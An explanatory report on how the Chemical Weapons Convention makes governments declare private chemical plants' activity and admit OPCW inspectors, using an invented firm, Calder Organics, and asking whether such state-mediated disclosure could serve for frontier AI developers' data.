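# Chemical Weapons Convention industry declarations as a model for disclosing private AI data between states

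## Why a chemical weapons treaty has to look inside private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and sets up international checks on civilian chemical plants. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs it. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 193 member states, so only a handful of countries are outside the treaty.

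Each member promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do these things. It must also destroy any chemical weapons, and any factories for making them, under its control. These promises bind governments, but most of the OPCW's inspections take place at ordinary industrial plants because of how the negotiators defined a chemical weapon.

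### A ban on purposes

The CWC's ban depends on what a chemical is intended for, not on whether it appears in the treaty's lists of dangerous chemicals. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official treaty text, defines toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes cover industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a means of warfare, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

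The general purpose criterion, as specialists call it, considers both the intended use of a chemical and the amount held. The amount matters because outsiders can check it, whereas they cannot inspect a manager's intentions. If a plant holds ten times what its customers could use, the excess needs explaining, whatever its managers say they intend.

Chlorine is the usual example of an industrial chemical that can also be a weapon. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out that industry uses it all over the world and that it appears on none of the treaty's lists, yet attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years. During the investigation of the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, people asked whether chlorine was a chemical weapon. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench, answers that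 it is when someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to harm. The article adds that the negotiators defined chemical weapons by purpose partly to cover toxic chemicals that nobody had yet invented.

The treaty's three Schedules tell governments which chemicals to watch, ranking them by the risk they pose and by how much civilian use they have. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter on the treaty's trade rules by OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar, gives examples from each Schedule.

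| List | Civilian importance | Examples | Lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective work |
| Schedule 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol; dimethyl methylphosphonate | Textile dyeing; flame retardants |
| Schedule 3 | Often large | Phosgene; triethanolamine | Plastics; cosmetics and cement |

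### Why a private plant worries a foreign government

Thiodiglycol is used both to dye cloth and to make mustard gas. A foreign government that studies a thiodiglycol plant through satellite photographs and trade statistics will see much the same thing whichever use the owner intends. To tell the difference, it would need to know how much thiodiglycol the plant made, who bought it and what the buyers did with it. In a market economy, those facts are in a company's books, and the company has commercial reasons to keep them from competitors and no duty to show them to a foreign state.

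A government could secretly order weapons chemicals from a private firm and hide the order in the firm's normal trade. A firm could sell to someone else's weapons programme, with or without its own government's knowledge. And a plant that makes only civilian products today might be converted quickly to weapons production. The treaty's drafters had this last case in mind. In OPCW's text, the criteria inspectors use to judge the risk at a Schedule 2 site include its "capability and convertibility" for starting to make, store and fill toxic chemicals.

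Companies cannot join the CWC, so the treaty makes each government responsible for the companies on its territory. Every member must ensure that anyone within its jurisdiction handles toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. It must pass laws that make it a crime to do anything the treaty forbids states to do, and those laws must also apply to its citizens abroad. It must also open certain private activities to international checks.

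Those checks are meant to provide interstate reassurance, which means giving another government grounds to believe that a feared activity is not taking place. Reassurance is not proof, since no amount of data about known plants can rule out a hidden one. It also doesn't require trust, and governments that trust each other less need it more. The treaty's annex on confidential information states the aim in similar words, entitling members to the data they need "to be assured of the continued compliance" of the others.

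A ban without such data gives its members less assurance that others are complying. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses, including the CWC and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union belonged to the biological treaty but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The other members learned little from the Soviet promise alone, though one case cannot show that inspectors would have caught the programme sooner.

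### Four parties and one number

Company data passes through four hands under the CWC. The company comes first, because it owns the plant and keeps the records.

Each member must set up a National Authority, a government office that deals with the OPCW and with other members. It collects the data from companies, submits it and accompanies inspectors. Britain's is in the energy ministry, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority* describes one of the office's tasks as gathering information about the use of certain toxic chemicals. A National Authority sends The Hague a declaration, a formal statement by a government about chemicals and plants on its territory or under its jurisdiction.

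The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, receives the declarations. Its members, including the inspectors, may not take instructions from any government. If they have a doubt about a country's compliance that they cannot resolve with that country, they must report it to the OPCW's Executive Council, which is made up of 41 elected member states.

The other member states are the last party, and the whole process is meant to inform them. They can obtain some of the declared data. A member that still has doubts can ask another government directly for an explanation, and that government must answer within ten days. Any member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, though OPCW records show no such request in 2024.

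Suppose a company makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year and sells all of it to dye works in its own country. This is well above the one-tonne declaration threshold for the chemical, so the company reports the figure to its National Authority. The National Authority lists the site in the country's annual declaration, which is due within 90 days of the end of the year. The entry gives the company's name, the address, the plant's capacity, the 40 tonnes and the purpose, which is sale to other domestic industry. The National Authority also adds the 40 tonnes to the output of any other domestic producers and declares the sum as aggregate national data, a country-wide total that names no company. The Technical Secretariat receives both entries and can send inspectors to compare the declared amount with the plant's records. Another member state may ask the Technical Secretariat for its list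 of declared sites. That list includes the company, the address, the chemical, the plant's main activities and whether it makes, processes or consumes the chemical, but not the 40 tonnes, the capacity or the purpose.

From the list alone, a foreign government learns that the plant exists and is subject to international rules. It has to rely on the Technical Secretariat to judge whether 40 tonnes is a sensible amount for the dye trade.

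In state-mediated disclosure, a company reports to its government, and the government reports to other states or to an international body. This is easier for the company to accept because it never has to deal with a rival power. But the data passes through a government that other states may suspect, and if that government colludes with the company, both reports will be false. The CWC addresses this by having international staff, who do not answer to the declaring government, check some of the declarations on site.

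### Stockpiles and permitted industry

The CWC runs two quite different systems of checks, and only one of them concerns ordinary companies.

Articles III to V deal with existing chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Each member had to declare these within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, allow continuous checks, and destroy them. Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in the two main categories. The original deadline for destroying the weapons was 2007, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The OPCW says it has verified the destruction of everything declared, except about three tonnes that members withdrew for permitted purposes. Inspectors still have to deal with weapons left from older wars, chiefly in China, which has declared more than 153,000 items that Japan abandoned there. Members have destroyed nearly 119,000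 of these.

Verifying that a state has destroyed its declared stocks does not prove that it has no chemical weapons, as the case of Syria shows. In 2024 an OPCW team was still trying to resolve gaps in the declaration Syria owed under a September 2013 decision. Syria had also used chemical weapons while a member, and Wasil and colleagues note that it lost some of its membership rights as a result. A government that misstates its own arsenal could also misstate what its companies produce.

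Article VI governs permitted activity. It gives every member the right to develop, produce, trade and use toxic chemicals for purposes that the treaty does not prohibit, and attaches duties that are lighter for more ordinary chemicals. The few facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals face systematic inspection and monitoring instruments on site. For Schedules 2 and 3, the treaty combines data monitoring with inspections. Members must also declare every "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), a plant site that makes unscheduled organic chemicals above a threshold quantity. The Technical Secretariat must avoid "undue intrusion" into lawful chemical work, and members must apply the article without hampering economic or technological development.

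Inspectors' work on destruction ends when the last weapon is destroyed, but governments will want to know about thiodiglycol for as long as anyone makes it. Article VI inspections already take up most of the inspectors' time. In 2024, they accounted for 200 of the OPCW's 229 inspections and 2,223 of its 3,530 inspector days. Rautenbach and Kumar describe the same shift, from disarming states that held weapons towards preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging.

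### The same question about AI

Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem because a few private companies build most of the leading systems. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is AI's closest equivalent to tonnage, a rough measure of scale that does not directly show purpose. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Like many chemicals, AI is dual-use, since a model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in a foreign power grid. A rival government has reason to ask how capable the next model will be, whether the developer's own armed forces will get it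 first, and who else might steal the weights, and the developer has most of the answers. At a British-hosted summit in 2023, as Wasil and colleagues recount, more than 20 states, including the United States and China, declared that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature".

The CWC interests people who think about AI agreements because under it governments already answer to each other for what private firms do. From their five cases, Wasil and colleagues conclude that powers to inspect and monitor were vital to the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart, and that every agreement has to balance openness against the protection of trade and state secrets. These cases cannot establish that a similar system would work for AI. Members of the CWC first agreed on what to forbid, so they can check declarations against a definite standard, while Washington and Beijing share no comparable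 ban on any kind of AI. A model's weights might also be carried out of a company on a memory stick, which is impossible with 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol. Given these differences, it is an open question what a frontier developer could report to its government, what that government could pass to a rival, and what the rival could reasonably conclude from it.

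## How company records become a government's declaration

The treaty's Verification Annex specifies which activities must be declared, above what quantity and by what date. National law requires companies to give the figures to their government, and the government declares them to The Hague. The annex is the same for every member, but national laws differ considerably, and some governments are better than others at finding the companies that should report.

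### The quantities that trigger a declaration

Part VI of the annex covers Schedule 1 chemicals, Part VII covers Schedule 2, Part VIII covers Schedule 3, and Part IX covers the unscheduled organic chemicals that OCPFs make.

Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have so little lawful use that Part VI requires reports on them and also limits each country to a total of one tonne at any time. Most production has to take place at one small government-approved plant, called the single small-scale facility. A country may run one other site that makes up to 10 kg a year for protective work, such as testing gas masks. It may also approve sites that make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for these civilian purposes does not have to declare it.

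Part VII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, applies to companies that use Schedule 2 chemicals as well as those that make them. It sets thresholds for production, processing and consumption. Production means making the chemical through a reaction. Processing means treating it physically, for example by diluting or purifying it, without turning it into another chemical. Consumption means converting it into another chemical. A firm that blends more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year into its dyes must therefore declare its site, as must the maker of the thiodiglycol. A trader who only buys and sells it has no site to declare, but the trader's imports and exports still count toward the national totals.

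For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production counts toward a declaration. A rule covering every user of triethanolamine, for instance, would include a very large number of firms with no connection to weapons.

Part IX covers discrete organic chemicals, which are separately identifiable compounds of carbon other than its oxides, its sulfides and metal carbonates. They include a large share of what the chemical industry makes, from solvents to the active ingredients of medicines. Part IX exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons (compounds of carbon and hydrogen alone), and in May 1997 the members agreed to leave out polymers too. A lower declaration threshold applies to "PSF chemicals", unscheduled organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant that already works with these elements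 is closer to being able to make a weapon.

The table gives the quantities from Parts VI to IX. The Schedule 3 inspection figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of Part VIII.

| Category | What counts | Declaration, per year | Routine inspection, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, single small-scale facility | Production | Any amount | Any amount |
| Schedule 1, protective work elsewhere | Production | Any amount, up to the 10 kg limit | Same as declaration |
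| Schedule 1, research, medicine or pharmaceuticals elsewhere | Production | Over 100 g, up to the 10 kg limit | Same as declaration |
| Schedule 2, BZ (an incapacitating agent) | Production, processing or consumption | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals (Part A) | Production, processing or consumption | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors (Part B) | Production, processing or consumption | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
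| Schedule 3 | Production | Over 30 tonnes of one chemical | Over 200 tonnes, adding together the chemicals that pass 30 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals, all together | Production by synthesis | Over 200 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| One PSF chemical | Production by synthesis in one plant | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |

The inspection threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals is ten times the declaration threshold, so a country's declaration includes sites too small for routine inspection.

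A company also needs to know how dilute a mixture must be to go undeclared, and the treaty left its members to work out guidelines for this. In May 2000 they agreed to exempt mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor. They settled the rule for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 only in December 2009, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect. That rule exempts mixtures with 1 per cent or less, and somewhat stronger ones if the yearly amount is small. Until members agree on such details, two governments can apply the same threshold in good faith and report different things.

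### What a declaration contains and what it leaves out

National Authorities work from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide with numbered forms for each category. The forms require less detail for more ordinary chemicals.

| Item | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site name, operator and address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the chemical | Yes | Yes | No, only product groups |
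| Amount in the past year | A figure | One of five ranges | One of three ranges |
| Production capacity | Yes | No | No |
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Main activities only |
| Plans for the next year | Yes | Yes | No |

Schedule 1 facilities give more than any of these, including what they stored and consumed.

Declarations give Schedule 2 amounts to three significant figures, so 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution becomes 7.80 tonnes of the pure chemical. For Schedule 3, the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced on the South African legal site acts.co.za, uses ranges, the lowest being 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest more than 100,000 tonnes. For OCPFs, the lowest range is under 1,000 tonnes and the highest is over 10,000 tonnes. PSF plants have a separate scale.

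Capacity means what a plant could make in a year, not what it did make. For a multipurpose plant, which makes different products in turn, the company has to calculate capacity as if the plant made only the scheduled chemical all year. A plant that makes 6 tonnes in a three-week run each year would have a declared capacity of roughly 100 tonnes. From the difference, an inspector can estimate how much more the plant could make without new equipment.

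For each Schedule 2 chemical, the purpose entry distinguishes use on site, domestic sale, direct export and anything else. For domestic sales, the form has boxes for other industry, a trader or another destination, and a space for the type of final product if the company knows it. For exports, the company lists the destination countries.

These entries omit customers' names, prices, individual shipments, recipes and the details of purification. The treaty requires the expected periods of production for the coming year, but the OPCW's guidance accepts three-month windows, and a company need not list each production run. A National Authority can mark each entry with a confidentiality level. Among the forms for the three categories, the OCPF form omits the most because it does not identify the chemicals. As a result, the Technical Secretariat often cannot tell from a form whether a site belongs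 on the list. According to the OPCW, most mistaken listings come to light only when inspectors arrive.

### Country totals and the yearly calendar

Besides the entries for individual sites, each government declares national totals for the scheduled chemicals. For each Schedule 2 chemical, it declares production, processing, consumption, imports and exports. For each Schedule 3 chemical, it declares production, imports and exports. It also breaks the trade figures down by partner country. Governments do not declare national totals for unscheduled chemicals.

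The same tonnage thresholds apply to these totals, but for the country as a whole. Suppose forty small firms each import one tonne of triethanolamine in a year. Each is far below 30 tonnes and none makes the chemical, so no site is declarable. But the country has imported 40 tonnes and must declare them. For an accurate total, the government must collect figures from firms far below the threshold for declaring a site. The members' guidelines cover how governments should report the totals but not how they should gather the data. If 25 of the 40 tonnes came from one country, the breakdown may show "<30" for that country instead of the actual figure.

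A national production total conceals each company's output only when several companies contribute to it. If a country has only one producer of a chemical, the total is that producer's output with the name removed.

Governments declare past activities once a year and planned activities by two earlier deadlines. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the deadlines for the latest round, which many governments missed.

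| Deadline | What the government files |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | Schedule 1 production planned for 2026 |
| 1 November 2025 | Schedule 2 and 3 activity planned for 2026 |
| Five days before the activity starts | Schedule 2 or 3 activity added to the plan during the year |
| 31 March 2026 | Everything done in 2025, including national totals and the OCPF list |

A new member must file its initial declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. For Schedule 2 sites, these cover each of the three previous years.

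Declarations of planned activity let the Technical Secretariat schedule inspections for when a plant will be running, but many governments file additional plans late. The OPCW often learns of these plans only from the next declaration of past activity or during an inspection.

When an OCPF dropped below the threshold, some governments used to leave it out of their yearly update, thinking that this removed it from the list. The Technical Secretariat took the omission to mean that nothing had changed, kept the site on its list and sometimes sent inspectors to a plant that no longer qualified. Since 2008 it has recommended that governments replace the whole list each year. Governments now do so for about 99 per cent of OCPFs, and these wasted inspections have become less common.

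### One invented plant

Calder Organics is an invented company with one site and three production buildings. In 2025 it made 6 tonnes of dimethyl methylphosphonate (DMMP), a Schedule 2 chemical used as a flame retardant, and sold 4 tonnes to textile finishers at home and 2 tonnes to a customer in Japan. In a second building it made 150 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, for cosmetics firms. In the third it made 900 tonnes of butyl acetate, a paint solvent that contains only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen.

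The site falls under three parts of the annex, so the National Authority has to declare it under all three. The table uses the OPCW's form numbers. The government fills in these forms from whatever return its own law requires Calder to file.

| Product | Declaration test | OPCW forms for 2025 | Amount the OPCW receives | Inspection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tonnes of DMMP | Over 1 tonne, so declarable | 2.2, 2.3, 2.3.1, 2.3.2, 2.4 | 6.00 tonnes | Under 10 tonnes, so not inspectable |
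| 150 tonnes of triethanolamine | Over 30 tonnes, so declarable | 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 | 30 to 200 tonnes | Under 200 tonnes, so not inspectable |
| 900 tonnes of butyl acetate | Over 200 tonnes, so declarable | 4.1 | Under 1,000 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes, so inspectable |

The five DMMP forms cover the site, the building, the type of activity, the capacity and the chemical. The chemical form lists 6.00 tonnes produced, 2.00 tonnes exported to Japan, and a domestic sale to other industry. The triethanolamine forms cover the site, the building and the chemical. The solvent, butyl acetate, needs one form, which gives a product group and the number of plants but doesn't name the chemical.

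Only the solvent makes Calder subject to routine inspection. The flame retardant, which is much closer to a weapon, is 4 tonnes below its inspection threshold. The treaty's risk ratings are based on quantity within each category, so a site with a small amount of a sensitive chemical can be rated a lower risk than one with a large amount of a harmless chemical. Inspectors who visit the solvent building also check that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

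At the start of November 2024, Calder's government declared that the site expected to make 5 tonnes of DMMP in 2025, most of it between April and June, and between 30 and 200 tonnes of triethanolamine. It declared no forecast for the solvent. In May 2025 a new order raised the DMMP plan to 6 tonnes. Any increase in a planned Schedule 2 amount needs a new declaration at least five days before the extra work starts, so Calder had to tell its National Authority early enough for it to file one. Calder also made 30 tonnes more triethanolamine than planned, but this needed no notice because the total stayed within the declared range.

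The National Authority then adds Calder's figures to the country's totals. The 6 tonnes count toward DMMP production, the 2 tonnes toward exports to Japan and the 150 tonnes toward triethanolamine production. Japan should report a matching import of 2 tonnes, though importers' and exporters' figures often disagree. The butyl acetate does not appear in any total.

If Calder gave up DMMP at the end of 2025, the site would still belong in the declarations for 2026 and 2027, with a figure of zero, because the Schedule 2 rules cover three calendar years. If it gave up triethanolamine, that part of the site would drop out after one year. If Calder bought 60 tonnes of another Schedule 3 chemical as an ingredient and used it all up, Part VIII would not require a site declaration for that or any larger amount. If it imported the chemical, though, the 60 tonnes would count towards the national import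 total.

### The national law behind the forms

The system works only if Calder has a legal duty to tell its government what it made. Article VII of the treaty requires each member to pass laws creating such duties and to set up a National Authority, in accordance with its own constitution. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compared how the early members did this. Edward Tanzman of Argonne, a US national laboratory, and Barry Kellman, a law professor, prepared the paper for an OPCW seminar in Beijing.

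Most governments took the simplest route and gave one agency the power to demand whatever information it needed. Japan instead required makers of certain chemicals to hold a permit, keep a production diary and submit it to the trade ministry on fixed dates. Permits are more work for everyone, but they let the government identify the reporting companies before their first reports are due. Sweden added the CWC data to its existing reporting system for hazardous products and required companies to report on the past year by 15 January, well before the treaty's deadline at the end of March.

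The penalties varied just as widely. According to Tanzman and Kellman, a German company could face an administrative fine of up to 100,000 Deutschmarks, even for a careless omission. In Canada, a serious case could bring a fine of $500,000 or five years in prison. They argued that without any penalty, a reporting duty relies on good will alone, and too few firms will comply.

#### Britain

Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the treaty took effect. The law requires companies, universities, other bodies and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it requests and to admit OPCW inspectors. The National Authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). These organisations file through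 a secure online database.

Britain's 2025 returns, which covered the previous year, came from one organisation for Schedule 1 chemicals, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for unscheduled organic chemicals. Another 253 supplied data for the national totals. This last group is so large because Britain sets no minimum quantity for the totals, and a firm that handled a small drum of a Schedule 2 chemical has to report it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's form for these totals covers one site, so a company with several sites fills in one for each.

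Even so, the government can't be certain that it has found everyone. The number of organisations reporting for the totals rose from 193 in 2010 to 289 in 2012, while the number filing Schedule 3 site declarations stayed at five. The department does not explain the increase, which may reflect a change in how officials searched or counted as much as a change in trade.

Britain requires a separate licence for anyone who makes, holds or uses Schedule 1 chemicals, with a few exemptions. It issued 11 of these licences in 2025, two of which allowed production. Anyone who fails to supply information and has no reasonable excuse commits an offence. When Tanzman and Kellman wrote, the penalty was a fine, and a director or manager was personally guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent or because of their neglect.

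#### The United States

The United States implements the convention through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The State Department is the National Authority, but companies report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the regulations. Each company has to work out for itself whether it has passed the thresholds in those regulations, whereas the British authority starts from a list of organisations to contact.

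BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, the bureau's guidance page for industry, separates declarations from reports. Declarations cover production, processing and consumption, and reports cover imports and exports, in both cases only above certain thresholds. An American importer below the threshold files nothing, while a British importer of the same amount does file. In the example of the forty small importers, the British method would count all 40 tonnes and the American method could miss them.

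The penalties in the 1998 Act go further than the British fine. The Act set civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each failure to keep or submit records and up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection, and inflation adjustments have since raised both figures. A person who knowingly breaks these rules can also go to prison for up to a year. Making or using a chemical weapon is a separate crime with far heavier sentences.

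#### How anyone knows the returns are right

The Technical Secretariat first reviews declarations on paper. When a declaration has gaps or apparent errors, it writes to the government for clarification. If the problem leaves it unable to tell whether a site is subject to inspection, it sends a reminder after 60 days and informs the Executive Council after 90. It also compares the declarations of trading partners.

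Inspectors check the declared figures against the plant itself, but they see only a small part of what companies report. Britain had five OPCW inspections in 2025, three at sites that make unscheduled organic chemicals. At one of those three, the inspectors took samples for analysis. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero records no unresolved issues from any of the inspections. The three industrial inspections compare with 75 organisations that had filed site declarations for Schedule 2 or unscheduled chemicals. The 253 organisations that contributed only to the national totals are below the site thresholds, so routine inspections do not cover them. The main outside check on their returns is a comparison with other countries' trade figures, which does not cover chemicals that never crossed a border.

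The errors the OPCW finds include both unnecessary declarations and missing ones. Some firms declare plants that don't qualify, such as a pesticide plant that only mixes active ingredients bought elsewhere, or one that makes sulfuric acid, which contains sulfur but no carbon. In other cases, a Schedule 2 or 3 site runs for several years before its government identifies and declares it. The OPCW then advises the government to correct all the earlier declarations as far as the company's records allow. Unnecessary declarations waste inspectors' time, but missing a site is more serious, and a check that starts from the list of declared sites is badly suited to finding one.

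The US government files its declaration for the past year by the end of March, so inspectors work from older data for the first three months of the year. To avoid unnecessary inspections, BIS invites companies that will not produce more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled chemicals in 2026 to say so by 14 December, before the new year's inspections begin.

### The late American start

The United States ratified the CWC just before the treaty took effect, so its initial declarations were due by 29 May 1997. The government could declare its weapons stockpile from its own records, but it had no power to demand data from private plants because Congress had not yet passed a law to carry out the treaty.

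FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an advisory that the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro wrote for its clients that spring, warned that the reporting deadlines would probably slip. Senator Richard Lugar had introduced a bill, but the House had no similar one before it. The Commerce Department's export bureau, which later became BIS, said it needed 42 more staff and $5 million. The advisory cited official estimates that the treaty would affect about 10 American companies under Schedule 1, 100 facilities under Schedule 2, 1,000 firms under Schedule 3 and 3,000 makers of other organic chemicals.

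Congress passed the Implementation Act in October 1998. The Commerce Department published its regulations on 30 December 1999, and companies then needed time to fill in their first returns. The United States sent its industry declarations to The Hague in the spring of 2000, about three years late.

The delay shifted the burden of inspection to other countries. Routine industrial inspections apply only to declared sites, so inspectors had no list of American commercial plants to choose from. Britain already had its law in place and collected returns in 1997 from 9 organisations for Schedule 2, 11 for Schedule 3 and 132 for unscheduled chemicals. Its Schedule 2 and 3 sites received nine inspections in 1998 and 1999, while American competitors received none. Inspections of American commercial plants began later in the same year that the United States filed its declaration. The gap arose because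 the American government had accepted an international duty before it had the domestic power to fulfil it, not because companies had concealed anything.

The United States now files on time. According to OPCW, it submitted its declarations for 2024 on 17 and 28 March 2025, ahead of the deadline, and was on time again for 2025. Britain also met both deadlines.

### Whose plant is it?

The state where a plant stands declares it, whoever owns it. If a German group buys Calder Organics, whose site is in Britain, Britain still declares the site and Germany has nothing to file about it. The OPCW's form has space for the owner or operator, but the address must be that of the plant, not the company's head office. The OPCW also recommends that a site keep its identifying code when its owner changes, so that an old plant doesn't look like a new one.

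The rule follows from which government has the power to act. A government can send officials to a factory on its own soil and prosecute the managers, while a foreign parent company's government would have to ask permission. The Verification Annex, in the copy that FAS keeps online, applies the same idea to inspections. It defines the inspected state as the one on whose territory, or in a place under whose jurisdiction or control, the inspection happens, with an exception for a state's own facility on another country's territory, such as a military base abroad. Britain's National Authority likewise covers the Crown Dependencies and Overseas Territories as well as the United Kingdom.

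Trade figures are similarly based on physical movement. Under voluntary guidelines from 2008, an importing country names the state that dispatched the chemical, even if it was made elsewhere, and leaves out countries the shipment only passed through.

A multinational company may therefore appear in several countries' declarations, and no government reports on the whole group. Plants in countries outside the treaty do not appear in any declaration. Trade rules partly close this gap. Since April 2000, members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, except for dilute mixtures and packaged consumer goods. Calder could avoid declaring its DMMP building by moving it to a non-member state, but it would lose its textile customers at home and its buyer in Japan.

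## How plants are chosen and inspected

Governments had declared 5,502 industrial facilities by the end of 2024, and 5,072 of them were large enough to be inspected. The OPCW inspected 200 that year. Calder Organics, the invented company, could be inspected in any year because of its solvent building.

### Choosing a site

Schedule 1 facilities are few enough for inspectors to visit often. There were 28 at the end of 2024, and inspectors went to 11 of them.

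The Technical Secretariat chooses Schedule 2 sites by risk. Under Part VII of the Verification Annex, a site above the inspection threshold first receives an initial inspection, which helps the Secretariat decide how often to return. The Secretariat considers the plant's capacity and convertibility, how toxic the chemical and its end products are, and how much of the chemical and its ingredients the site stores. In 2024 inspectors visited 42 of the 229 inspectable Schedule 2 sites, a rate of about one visit per site every five and a half years. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms that may be inspected, gives the British average as one visit every three to four years.

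There are far more Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, so the Technical Secretariat picks them by computer in a weighted random draw. Parts VIII and IX of the annex require the draw to spread inspections fairly around the world and to take account of what the Technical Secretariat knows about each site. The software also considers whether and how recently inspectors have visited. A site that makes both Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals could come up in both draws, so since 2014 a visit under one heading has counted as a visit under the other. British officials tell companies they cannot estimate how often inspectors will visit an OCPF.

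### The limit for each country

The annex also limits how many of these randomly chosen inspections a country can receive each year. The maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs the country has declared, up to a total of 20. No site may receive more than two in a year. The national limit does not apply to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspections.

The table applies the formula to three invented countries. The last column gives the average chance of a visit if the Technical Secretariat used the country's whole allowance on different sites.

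| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Three plus 5 per cent | Yearly limit | Highest average chance for one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% |

The limit on a country's inspections stops rising at 340 sites. After that, each new site lowers the chance that inspectors will visit any of the others, so they are less likely to visit a given site in a country with a very large chemical industry than in one with a medium-sized industry. The limit keeps a few countries with large industries from taking up most of the inspectors' time, but those countries also have the most sites where something could be hidden.

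Most countries receive far fewer inspections than their limit. In Britain, 66 organisations declared unscheduled chemicals. If each had one site, Britain's limit for inspections of those sites would be six, and it had three in 2025. Inspectors visited industrial plants in 39 countries that year, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). At the end of 2024, 80 countries had at least one plant open to inspection.

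### Notice and arrival

The Technical Secretariat notifies the government, which tells the company. Calder's National Authority would telephone the person who files the company's declarations as soon as the notice arrived, then confirm in writing when the inspectors were coming, who they were and what they would focus on. For an OCPF like Calder's, the notice must come at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the site. For a Schedule 2 site, the minimum is 48 hours. For a Schedule 1 facility, the notice must come at least 24 hours before the inspectors land in the country.

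An ordinary team has two to four inspectors. They fly to one of the host country's designated airports, where British officials meet them and open the mandate. This document, signed by the OPCW's Director-General, names the site and sets out the inspection's aims. The officials check the inspectors' United Nations passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. They must then get the team to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival.

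Three British officials usually stay with the inspectors for the whole inspection. Two come from the National Authority and the third is a technical adviser from Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. They have to make sure the inspectors get everything the treaty entitles them to, but they also protect the company's secrets and keep the inspectors within the treaty's limits. Before a first inspection, officials may have visited the site to explain the process to its managers. The officials who help the company prepare work for the same government that signed the declaration, which may not reassure a suspicious foreign government.

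### At the plant

The visit starts with a briefing by the company, which may last up to three hours, though one hour is usually enough. It covers the site's history, layout and safety rules, the declared production, and any scheduled chemicals on site that are outside the scope of the inspection. Inspectors need this because, as the UK government warns companies, they arrive knowing little or nothing about the manufacturing process. They may then tour the site before agreeing an inspection plan with the company and the National Authority.

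During the physical inspection, inspectors look at the production plants and control rooms, and usually ask to see laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment areas, workshops and disused buildings. They can have locked buildings opened and can question staff. Both powers are subject to managed access, the rules by which a host shields sensitive items. Inspectors may watch employees operate equipment but do not operate it themselves.

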